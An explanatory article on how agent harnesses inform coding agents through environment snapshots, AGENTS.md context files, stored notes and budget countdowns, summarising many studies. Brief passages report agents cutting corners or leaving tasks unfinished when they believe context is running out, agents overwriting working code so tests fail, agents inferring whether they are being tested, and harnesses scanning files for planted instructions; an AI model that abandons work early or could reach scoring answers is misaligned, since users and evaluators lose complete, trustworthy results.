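Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had three models revise their own harnesses and found that each model needed different changes. The changes for Qwen3.5 included checking for required software in advance. Those for GLM-5 helped preserve environment settings between commands. These settings can include where the shell looks for programs, and the agent may lose them if each command starts in a fresh shell. A list of installed software wouldn't show whether settings persist, because that depends on how the harness runs commands.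 For MiniMax M2.5, the main changes concerned output files, the handling of tool results and unproductive loops, not the computer's contents. All three models improved, but each received several changes at once.

By October, the baseline harness in *CoTrace* included a snapshot listing the working folder, a 20-line outline of the files, and the available language interpreters and package managers. People had already tuned this baseline by hand over several rounds, and *CoTrace* estimates that measuring improvements against a much simpler harness would have roughly doubled their apparent size. Similarly, adding a snapshot to a bare harness may look impressive partly because the harness lacks other basic help.

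### Why comparing products does not isolate the snapshot

Public leaderboards already contain scores for agents with and without a snapshot, but comparing those scores is misleading.

Claude Code describes the computer to the model in every session. With Opus 4.6, it scored 58.0% on TerminalBench-2, the lowest of the ten harnesses that Lee and colleagues list for that model. With Haiku 4.5, it scored 27.5%, while mini-swe-agent, whose published description doesn't mention telling the model about the computer, scored 29.8%. These scores alone don't show that describing the computer makes agents worse.

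Guo and colleagues divide a harness into six connected parts, and two products can differ in all six. Claude Code is also designed for people who can answer questions and correct the agent, whereas in a benchmark the agent gets one instruction and no further input from people. These differences hide any effect of five lines about the computer.

*CoTrace* studies changes made on top of its baseline, so it doesn't report what the snapshot contributes. The baseline would suit a proper test of this, because the snapshot is one entry in a list of components. A researcher could run the same tasks several times with and without that entry, leaving the other components in place.

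### Whether the agent could look for itself

A capable agent can look up a missing folder with one command, or get a whole snapshot in one step by joining the commands in the table above. So for most tasks, leaving out the snapshot probably adds only a step and a few seconds. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the snapshot did not help on 82 of the 89 tasks.

Lee and colleagues reply that a few lost steps can matter when steps are limited. Three steps are 15% of a limit of 20, but only 1.5% of a limit of 200. A snapshot should therefore help most on short jobs with tight step limits, and very little on tasks that run for hours.

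Their other reply is that an early wrong assumption can spoil much of the work that follows. Suppose an agent has to draw a scene by path tracing and assumes that a certain Python graphics library is installed. It designs the program around the library, writes 200 lines and then gets an error. If it can't install the library, it has to redesign the program for whatever is available. It could have avoided this by running a one-second command to check for the library before choosing a design.

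Sometimes an agent overlooks installed software without getting an error. It may write its own filter for web pages, test it on a few simple examples, see it work and report success, with no sign in the output that BeautifulSoup was already available. Park and colleagues used Opus 4.6, which can run `pip list` itself, but having the harness run it still proved worthwhile in their search.

Weaker models seem more likely to guess wrongly. In a small pilot in *CoTrace*, a model with 31 billion parameters kept assuming that commands existed when they didn't. After the harness began checking the environment in advance, the model solved four tasks instead of two. Lee and colleagues' finding that Haiku gained more than Opus fits this pattern, though all these numbers are small. If newer models reliably check their environment before they choose a design, a snapshot will mostly save them time.

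As with dates, giving an agent a fact doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it well. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested a general agent built on Codex in several environments, including a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. The agent always had a written description of the games that explained when to reset after losing. When a simple script made this decision instead, the agent closed about 34% to 60% of the gap between it and an agent designed for these games.

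More information can even make agents perform worse. In Rodionov's maze game, agents using GPT-5.5 did worse on the final maze after working through seven tutorial mazes. The tutorials helped GPT-5.6-sol at one effort setting and had small, mixed effects at a higher one. Tutorials leave an agent far more text to sort through than a snapshot does, so this is mainly a reason not to add material without limit. Park and colleagues' harness addresses the problem by pairing the package list with an instruction to look at it and prefer established libraries.

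An agent can't learn everything it needs by inspecting the computer. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, the small model in *CoTrace* at first scored zero on every task. Raising its output limit stopped its answers from being cut off, but it still never submitted one, because a fault in the software that built the prompt had dropped the only text explaining how to submit. The model began to earn rewards after the researchers restored that text and corrected the working folder. They made both repairs together, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped, but the model could not have found out what the scoring program required by running commands.

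### What files and the network reveal beyond the task

An agent that looks for a software library may also come across private information. The path to a home folder often contains the user's name. A git history records who changed each file and when, usually with their email address. Settings files can name a company's servers and databases, and carelessly written ones may contain passwords. An agent can still read all this in a sandbox that limits only what it can change.

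The agent can also infer what kind of environment it is in from the files it finds. Years of documents and holiday photographs suggest someone's own laptop, while a new container with one task folder and nothing personal suggests an automated job or a test. Neither inference is certain. For example, many companies run ordinary work in new containers.

An agent can also use files to learn about events the model does not remember. In each round of Lee and colleagues' search, the programming agent read 69 to 99 files (median 82). About 41% were the code of earlier harnesses, and 40% were logs of what happened when agents used them. One evaluation could produce up to ten million tokens of records, ten times the context window of a current Claude model, so the agent had to search for the relevant parts.

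In the tenth round, it cited a result from a separate, earlier search, in which telling agents not to clean up running services had raised performance by 18 percentage points. That result agreed with what it had found in the first three rounds of its own run. It could cite the earlier search only because someone had kept the records where it could read them.

Such records can also describe the agent itself. Zhang and colleagues gave each model the editable parts of its own harness, a summary of patterns in its failures, and a list of changes it had already tried. The summary could show that a model tended to repeat failed commands across dozens of tasks, whereas a single task might show only that one command had failed.

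Researchers restrict file access when it could reveal too much. Park and colleagues let their programming agent read the harness's working code but not the scoring code or the benchmark data, where it might have found answers. Rodionov ran the agent and its task, a game, in separate containers, so the agent could learn about the game only by playing it and reading its output.

An agent with web access can learn much more. It can read a library's current documentation, look up recent events or find what its maker has published about it. It can often find out roughly where the computer is, or which cloud company owns it, by asking an outside service for the computer's public network address. A harness could put any of this in a snapshot, but the agent would rarely need it.

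An agent's own computer and its task environment may have different network access. In Rodionov's experiments, the agent's container could reach only the addresses needed to run the language model. The task environment was a separate system, and the framework allows such an environment to use the internet or to give the agent access through the actions available to it. A snapshot of the agent's container would show almost no network access, even if the agent could download a file through the environment.

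## Project instruction files and stored memory

An environment snapshot contains what a program can find out about a computer. It doesn't include a team's decision to stop using a library, or the reason nobody may edit a certain folder. People write this kind of information in a project's context files. Some agents also keep their own notes from one session to the next.

### What context files contain

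The most widely shared format is AGENTS.md, which began with Codex. OpenAI has since contributed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body it set up with Anthropic and Block. The format's website, AGENTS.md, counts more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. The format has no required sections, as Kearns (2026) explains in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*. Claude Code's own version is CLAUDE.md. A short file might look like this:

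```
This is a web shop written in Python 3.12.
The code that answers web requests is in src/api/handlers/.
The full set of tests takes over 20 minutes.
Before finishing, run: uv run pytest tests/unit
Never edit src/payments/ without asking.
```

The first three lines describe the project, and an agent could check each of them. The last two are instructions. Nothing in the code could show that the rule about payments is true or false, because it records what the team wants. The line about testing also implies that the folder `tests/unit` exists.

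People often word descriptions of code as commands. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, give the example "Use print() for progress messages", which describes how the code worked when someone wrote the line. If the team later changes the code, the description becomes false but still reads as a command.

A survey of 328 Claude Code files found that 72.6% had a section on the project's architecture, according to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026).

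### How the harness loads them

According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex first reads a personal file from the user's home folder, then at most one file from each folder on the path from the project's top folder down to the current one. It stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB, very roughly 8,000 tokens. Because the general files come first, a long one at the top of a project can use up the limit before Codex adds the specific file closest to the work.

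Claude Code loads the instruction files in the current folder and every folder above it when a session starts. It loads a subfolder's instruction file only when the agent opens something in that subfolder. Recent versions read AGENTS.md if the project has no CLAUDE.md. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file, because the model follows longer files less reliably.

Anthropic's documentation describes project instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and directs users to settings to block anything that must never happen. The harness uses stronger wording with the model. According to Xu and Wu, it introduces the file by stating that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that the model must follow them exactly.

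Some harnesses check context files before using them, because a file can come from a stranger. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the Hermes harness scans each file for planted instructions and blocks the whole file if it finds any.

Claude Code and Codex both have a command that makes the agent explore the project and write its instruction file, so developers don't have to.

### A test with and without the files

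*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether these files help agents solve real programming problems. Existing benchmarks came from popular projects that had no context files, so the team built CTXBench. They collected 5,694 proposed code changes from 12 less-known Python projects whose developers had written context files averaging 641 words, then filtered them down to 138 tasks. An AI agent wrote a standard description of each task and new tests to check the solution, and the researchers reviewed both.

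They also used SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had a context file, so the team could only compare having a generated file with having none. On CTXBench they compared three conditions: no file, a file the agent generated with its maker's recommended command, and the developers' own file.

They ran four agents once on every task: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. An agent succeeded if its change passed all the tests.

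| Comparison | Tasks | Change in success | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file against none | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated file against none | CTXBench | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers' file against none | CTXBench | +2.4% | 0.21 | about +19% |
| Developers' file against generated | CTXBench | Developers' file better | 0.038 | about −3% |

With the developers' files, each agent completed on average about three more tasks out of 138. If the files had no effect, an average gain at least that large would still occur by chance about a fifth of the time (p ≈ 0.2). The files may help a little, but this experiment was too small to tell. The increases in cost from generated files were far too consistent to be due to chance.

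The advantage of developers' files over generated ones is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but it is one of four comparisons and would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Generated files did no better when a stronger model wrote them. The stronger model's files raised success on SWE-bench Lite by 2% and lowered it on CTXBench by 3%.

### How correct information can raise the cost

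The files affected how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a program for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and less than once per hundred tasks when no file did. With a context file, agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. On CTXBench, GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens (the text a model writes to itself before it acts) when it had the developers' files.

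Most of the extra cost came from what the agent did after reading the file. Claude Code's average cost per task rose by 15 cents, from $1.15 to $1.30. A 641-word file is about 850 tokens, and sending it in 45 requests costs about 2.3 cents with caching at the prices used earlier.

Suppose an agent has to fix a rounding error in a shop's invoices. Without a context file, it finds the function, corrects one line, runs the nearest test and stops. With a context file, it also formats the code, checks the data types and runs all the tests for the invoice folder, because the team asks for these steps in the file. The file is accurate and the agent follows all of it, but the correction and the score are the same in both runs.

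Gloaguen and colleagues found no sign that project overviews saved agents steps. They counted how many steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the developers' real solution had changed. Context files did not meaningfully reduce this number for any agent, although nearly all the files that three of the four models generated contained an overview. An agent with a search command can probably find the right file about as fast as it can work out the location from a description. GPT-5.1 mini became slower, partly because it searched for the context files and read them again when they were already in its prompt.

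The scores don't measure everything the files are for. For example, a team may want every change formatted in its own style, which a test of whether the invoice total is right doesn't check. Gloaguen and colleagues accept that context files are useful for unusual practices like this. They recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to information missing from the project's other documentation.

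The files may also have had less to add because the task descriptions were detailed and models know Python and its usual tools well from training. A file for an obscure language with its own test program might help much more.

### Running time, and a second test of success

A month earlier, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reported in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that context files make agents faster. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, do each of 124 small tasks from 10 projects twice, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without. With the file, the median running time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median output fell 16.6%, from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. The median total hardly changed, because most tokens are input.

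The study did not measure whether the changes were correct. It checked 50 of the tasks to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt, but this check would not reveal a fast, wrong solution.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) measured both success and effort with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The tasks came from three Python projects. Khatri ran each task three times with no file, three times with the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, and three times with a folder of reference pages that the agent could open as needed, for a total of 288 scored runs.

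| | No file | Full file in the prompt | Pages to open as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 15 tasks | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, 17 tasks | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Khatri calculates that it would have detected even a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference would take at least 120 tasks.

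Khatri examined runs that had failed only one to four tests, where one missing fact might have made the difference. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. In another, it built a complete optimisation but introduced a subtle bug. A description of the project would not have prevented these errors of design and precision. When Khatri reran two such tasks under all three conditions, adding the context never turned a failure into a success.

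One line in the AGENTS.md of a project called opshin did seem to save time. It warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the warning and 2.44 times with it, and the average duration fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This is only suggestive, because it comes from five tasks and Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards. But an agent can't look up this sort of fact quickly, because it has to wait for the tests to learn how long they take.

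These studies do not conflict on task success, because Gloaguen's team and Khatri found no clear effect and Lulla's team didn't measure it. They partly conflict on effort. With a context file, Codex wrote less text in Lulla and colleagues' experiment but reasoned more in Gloaguen and colleagues', while its running time and output changed by no more than 4% in Khatri's.

Khatri suggests that studies of single agents disagree because each agent has its own set of borderline tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex as well as Claude Code. Khatri also attributes Lulla and colleagues' savings to the mechanics of longer prompts, but a longer prompt would not by itself make an agent finish sooner or write less. The tasks may matter more. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines and selected context files that covered architecture and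 conventions, whereas the changes in CTXBench averaged 119 lines and some were far larger. Nobody has yet varied task size while keeping everything else the same.

Tuning a context file can help an agent solve more tasks. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that tries a context file on artificial bugs and then revises it. The refined files raised the share of solved tasks by 7.5 percentage points. The gain came from more runs ending with a solution that the benchmark could test, while finished solutions were no more likely to be correct than before.

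### When a line goes out of date

Teams often leave context files unchanged while the code changes. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of the context files had never been modified. They also cite a check of 356 public projects that flagged references to missing code in 23% of them. For 24 days in 2026, an AGENTS.md file in Codex's own repository contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

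Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the context file and the code disagreed about conventions, such as whether to report progress with print or with logging. They asked Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol to add a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%.

The agents had usually seen evidence that the file was outdated. Claude Code pointed out the disagreement between the file and the code in 79 of its 80 runs, but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. According to Xu and Wu, this happens because agents receive code as tool output, which ranks below a context file in the instruction hierarchy.

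They then added one sentence to the user's personal instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each conflict. Agents now followed the code in 91.4% of choices and passed the tests in every run.

The extra sentence has a drawback that the experiment could not show, because the file was always the outdated source. If a team changes the file first to say that new code should use logging, an agent with the extra sentence would keep writing print. The agent can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the file or the code is newer, though the git history might show it.

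Outdated facts about where things are do less damage to the result, and are harder to notice. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three real outdated lines from active projects, with each line left alone, corrected or deleted. Across 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed small bugs nearly every time under all three conditions, so correcting a line could hardly have raised the success rate.

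One of the lines gave a test command for a folder that had since moved, and agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the agents had sent its output through a second program to shorten it, and the shell reported that program's success. As a result, the first check of the repair tested nothing in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, though the agent recovered within a few steps.

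| Test command in the file | Sonnet's tool calls per run | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 7.8 | 40 of 40 |
| Corrected | 5.8 | 40 of 40 |
| Deleted | 7.8 | 40 of 40 |

A correct command therefore saved about two calls, while an outdated one led to as many calls as having none. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference, and Sonnet's saving is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. An outdated line about the location of some code made no difference in 84 runs, because no task needed that code.

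No agent repaired the context file in the 732 runs. In the 133 runs where an agent acted on an outdated line, it reported the mismatch to the user in only 21, so the next session would usually start with the same false fact. Claude Code now has a command that looks for such lines, `/doctor prompt-audit`, but it doesn't run automatically.

### Notes, user profiles and identity files

Agents can also write down what they learn. Claude Code saves notes on build commands, debugging and the user's preferences, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of them into each new session, according to Anthropic.

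OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, makes more use of such files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists them:

| File | What it holds | When the agent gets it |
|---|---|---|
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name, manner and emoji | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
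| AGENTS.md | Rules for behaviour and for using memory | Every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions with the user only |
| Dated notes | A log of each day | Today's and yesterday's, by recommendation |

Keeping MEMORY.md out of group chats presumably prevents other participants from learning private facts about the user. The user profile should contain only current preferences, while the dated notes record how those preferences changed.

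OpenClaw's standard *AGENTS.md* also describes the agent's own situation, including that "You wake up fresh each session" and that the files provide continuity between sessions. An agent that did not know this might promise to remember something and never write it down.

All this makes the prompt long. *MacAgentBench* (2026) records an OpenClaw system prompt of 675 lines and over 33,000 characters. Seven workspace files supplied about 414 of those lines on a fresh installation. The full prompt is about 8,000 tokens, which would cost roughly 24 cents over a 50-step task with caching, at the prices used earlier.

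It is unclear what the identity files contribute to the work. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports no clear difference in the range of things five Claude Code agents did in a simulated island world when they ran without the SOUL.md file and with a shorter system prompt. The agents had no task to succeed or fail at, so this experiment, like the persona experiments, doesn't settle whether a true description of the agent helps.

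### What stored notes do for success

The evidence that notes about the task help is much stronger. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tests an agent trained to save notes in files during tasks too long for its context window. When the window filled up, the harness replaced its contents, and the agent had to continue from its saved notes.

At that moment the researchers split each run into three copies that differed only in their notes. One kept the agent's notes, one had blank files, and one had notes from a different task of the same kind. Blank files lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average across four kinds of task, and by 29.4 points in a shopping task. The wrong notes lowered it by 11.5 points on average, so most of the benefit came from what the notes contained about the task itself.

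The set-up partly explains the size of the drop. The researchers used only runs in which the agent had written something down, and they had trained it to depend on its notes. The break also came in the middle of a task, when an agent needs its earlier findings most.

Notes from earlier tasks are less reliably useful. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) finds that a stored memory helps mostly on tasks whose answer it contains. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), agents began each research task in a fresh session with summary cards from their earlier experiments. The correct cards gave Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol a start 2.6 to 5.9 points better than shuffled cards did, but worsened a measure of their progress over time. A Sonnet model showed the opposite pattern, and some very specific cards kept it using a weaker forecasting method.

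*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model kept rewriting its memory into new summaries. Its performance rose at first, then fell below that of an agent with no memory. The harm grew with the amount of rewriting, and no single bad note was responsible.

An old note can also stop an agent from checking for newer information. Suppose an agent installed a charting library in January 2026 and noted that version 4 was the newest. In December, a user asks for the latest release. The prompt gives the correct date, but the note gives a definite answer that seems to come from the agent's own work, so the agent installs version 4. Without the note, it would have had a reason to check. If the note had included the date of the lookup, the agent could have worked out that the answer was eleven months old.

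*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measured how missed updates affected a robot-control system whose choices depended on recorded facts. Over 202 trials, the system succeeded 39.1% of the time without memory and 74.3% with a full, current record. With that record, it made the right choice every time, and the remaining failures came from the robot's movements. When the record held the original facts but not later updates, the system succeeded no more often than without memory.

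People can correct an agent's stored notes without retraining the model. *Magnolia* (2026) describes a chemistry agent whose developers compared its work with and without memory. They found that the agent repeated mistakes in its stored notes, and that correcting the notes fixed its later work without any change to the agent or the model.

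## How much budget is left

Agents run under limits on tool calls, tokens, the context window, time and money. An agent can't learn from its notes on earlier work how much of each is left. The harness or the API usually keeps these counts outside the model, so a run can end without warning.

### What an agent can work out by itself

An agent can often estimate how much it has used. It can rarely find out the maximum.

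| Limit | What the agent could work out | What someone has to tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The number so far, by counting | The maximum |
| Tokens and context window | A rough guess from the length of the conversation | The exact count and the size of the window |
| Time | The current time, by running `date` | The deadline |
| Money | Very little | Prices, discounts for cached text and the maximum |

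Even counting becomes unreliable in long tasks, because the agent loses its early tool calls when the harness replaces them with a summary.

Suppose a developer allows an agent 50 tool calls to fix a bug. The agent has a working fix after 45 calls and starts on extra tests. The harness ends the run at call 50, before the agent has submitted anything, so the task counts as a failure. The agent could have submitted the fix at call 46 if it had known the limit, but it could not have found the limit by running a command.

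### Remaining-context notices in Claude models

According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, a documentation page from October 2025, the API began automatically reporting the remaining token budget to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. At the start of a conversation, it gave the model the total size of its context window, normally 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, it added a line such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". Anthropic trained the models to use these figures, and compared a model without them to a cooking show contestant without a clock.

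Fewer models now get these notices. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Context windows* lists only the same two models: "No other model receives these tags." In June, Anthropic had also listed Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has now retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms, so only Haiku 4.5 still gets the notices there. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 have windows five times as large and get no automatic notice.

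Claude Code shows the state of the context window to the user but not to the model, according to the page for really claude code's *context-awareness* plugin, which passes this information to the model. The plugin also estimates how many more tool calls will fit.

### A countdown that developers can turn on

Anthropic now offers developers an optional countdown instead, described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*. The developer sets a number of tokens for everything Claude does in response to one user message, and the API keeps the model informed of how many are left. In Anthropic's example, a developer gives Claude 100,000 tokens to check some code for security problems:

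| Request | What counts | Tokens | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning and a tool call | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | The tool's output (2,800), more reasoning and a second call (4,000) | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | The second tool's output (1,200) and the final report (6,000) | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The countdown includes each piece of text only once, however often the harness resends it.

The task budget is advisory. Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt, so a developer who needs a firm limit has to set one separately. Most current Claude models support task budgets through the API, but Claude Code and Claude Cowork do not.

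Anthropic suggests task budgets for controlling delays as well as cost, but tokens are a poor measure of time. If an agent starts a test suite that takes 20 minutes and prints three lines, the token countdown hardly moves. A harness could instead state a deadline and add the current time to each tool result.

Some harnesses tell the agent how much money it has left. According to *Task budgets countdown*, the Bernstein harness starts every turn with a line showing the remaining tokens, dollars and steps, for example "$0.42 of $1.50". Bernstein forcibly stops agents that exceed their budget, and its developers added the line so that an agent could finish properly before being stopped.

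### The Budget Tracker experiments

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a counter of this kind improves an agent's work. In the main experiments, agents answered difficult questions using two tools, one for searching the web and one for opening pages. Each tool had its own budget, so a budget of 100 allowed 100 searches and 100 pages.

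They define the agent's task as an optimisation problem:

maximise Acc_b(π) = E_x[1{ŷ_π(x) = y(x)}]

subject to c_i(x; π) ≤ b_i for every tool i and every question x

π is the agent's way of working, ŷ_π(x) is its answer to question x, and y(x) is the correct answer. 1{…} equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, and E_x averages this over all questions. c_i is the number of calls to tool i, and b_i is the limit on those calls. The agent should answer as many questions correctly as possible without exceeding any tool's limit on any question. It can't save searches on an easy question to use on a hard one.

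A plain agent made little use of a larger budget. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches per question with a budget of 30 and 14.2 with a budget of 100. It reached the limit of 30 on 9% of questions and never reached the limit of 100. It usually stopped because it believed it had found the answer or was stuck.

Liu and colleagues then added the Budget Tracker. After every tool result, the harness inserts four numbers: searches used, searches remaining, pages used and pages remaining. With a budget of 100, Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 12.6% to 14.6%.

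The team tested three models on three sets of questions, running each combination three times. The gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, and several were about as large as the variation between runs. But all nine combinations improved, which would happen only about once in 500 times if each were a coin toss, so the effect is probably real, though small.

The tracker also helped when the budget was tight:

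| Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp | Budget per tool | Accuracy | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Plain agent | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| Plain agent | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| With the tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With a budget of 10, the agent with the tracker matched the plain agent with a budget of 100 and cost 31% less. But part of this saving comes from the smaller budget, not the tracker. When both agents had a budget of 10, the tracker raised accuracy by 2.5 points and cost by 31%.

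### Larger gains where the limit cuts work short

Liu and colleagues saw much bigger effects in two other kinds of work, where they set one limit for all tool calls together.

| Task and model | Total tool calls allowed | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 customer-service tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| The same | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| 500 coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
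| The same | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The coding tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and the harness was mini-swe-agent. With a limit of 50 calls, the agent with the tracker solved about 93 more of the 500 tasks than the one without it, although both used about 46 calls on average. That difference in solved tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

The likely reason is that many plain agents ran out of calls before they submitted a repair. Their success rate rose from 36.8% to 63.0% when the limit increased from 50 to 70 calls, so the lower limit was cutting off useful work. On BrowseComp, the plain agent seldom reached its limit, and the tracker helped much less.

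These coding results are among the largest gains from any kind of situational information, but they depend on a call limit the experimenters chose. A developer can also avoid the problem by allowing more calls. An agent with 70 calls and no tracker solved more tasks than one with 50 calls and the tracker, and cost about 14% more.

### The counter comes with advice

The tracker includes more than information. Before the first step, the prompt tells the search agent how to spend its budget at each level:

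| Budget left | Searches to make at once | Pages to open | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5, on varied topics | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore widely |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3, more precise | 1 or 2 | Fill important gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 | At most 1 | Check one critical fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1 at most, if essential | 1 at most, if essential | Answer, or admit there is no answer |

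This is a sensible research strategy in its own right. An agent that starts with varied searches and narrows them later might do better even with only a rough idea of its budget, so the gain can't be credited to the numbers alone.

The study's ablations don't separate the effect of the counter from that of the advice. Liu and colleagues ran them on BATS, a more elaborate system that also plans its searches and checks its proposed answers. They removed the planning module, the checking module, or both, but never tested the counter or the advice alone. BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but each question took about 87 searches and cost about $1.10, eleven times the plain agent's cost.

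A proper test would run the same tasks with the counter only, the advice only, both, and neither. The advice probably matters more in open-ended research, where an agent has to choose between breadth and depth. In the coding tasks, a counter showing five calls left may be enough to make an agent submit its work.

### Whether agents can predict what they need

An agent that knows it has 20,000 tokens left still has to judge whether the job will take 5,000 or 50,000. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web research, programming and a simulated warehouse in which agents had to manage money, time and storage space.

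The researchers recorded each agent doing a task without enforcing a budget. They then replayed the record up to each step, added a summary of what the agent had used so far, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or predict that success was impossible. Because the researchers asked afterwards, the predictions didn't use up the agent's budget or change its work.

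For runs that succeeded, a range earned points only if it contained the true amount, and narrower ranges earned more:

score = 1 − (width of the range ÷ true amount remaining)

If the agent used 1,000 more tokens, a prediction of 900 to 1,100 scored 0.8. A prediction of 1,100 to 1,200 scored zero because it didn't include the true amount. A prediction of 500 to 1,500 also scored zero because its range was 1,000 tokens wide, as large as the true amount itself.

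Lin and colleagues report a weak correlation (about 0.35) between how often a model completes tasks and how well it predicts. In web research, for example, Opus 4.7 completed the most tasks (75.8%), but its predicted ranges contained the true amount only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fewer tasks (71.1%), but its ranges contained the true amount more often (36.5%).

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.35 between success rate and both of their measures of prediction, the share of ranges that contained the true amount and the ability to tell success from failure. They say it covers 20 combinations of model and task, but the warehouse task has no success rate, which leaves 15. The published scores for those 15 give a correlation of about 0.45 on either measure. With so few points, the true correlation could be close to zero or quite strong, so the study is weak evidence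 that prediction is a separate skill from doing the work.

In all 20 combinations, models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Even so, the predictions had some practical value. If a harness had stopped each run when the model first predicted that it could not succeed, it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. The success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

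Training can improve this judgement, but mostly for the task an agent trains on. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy at telling whether it could finish a puzzle. After further training, its estimated ranges contained the true amount 47% of the time, up from 10.5% at first. Other small models that trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score when they switched to another.

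A harness can sometimes make the forecast itself. In the warehouse, a simple calculation that assumed a constant rate of spending often predicted total cost as well as the models did. The models predicted storage space better than the calculation did, particularly early on.

### When notices make agents stop too early

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, found that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of context, even with plenty left (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). The same behavior had led Anthropic's engineers to clear the model's context window periodically. The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and gave precise but wrong figures. The reason is unclear, since the API was supposed to supply the correct number after each tool call.

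Cognition solved this by switching on the version with a million-token window but never using more than 200,000 tokens. The model then worked normally. At the time, this setting also changed the total in Anthropic's notice to one million, so the agent worked better when told its limit was higher than it really was.

The problem continued after Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to hand over the work, or does less of it. The most common trigger is a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to avoid showing the countdown if they can, and otherwise to tell the model it has "ample context remaining". That reassurance would be false if the context window were nearly full and the harness couldn't free any space.

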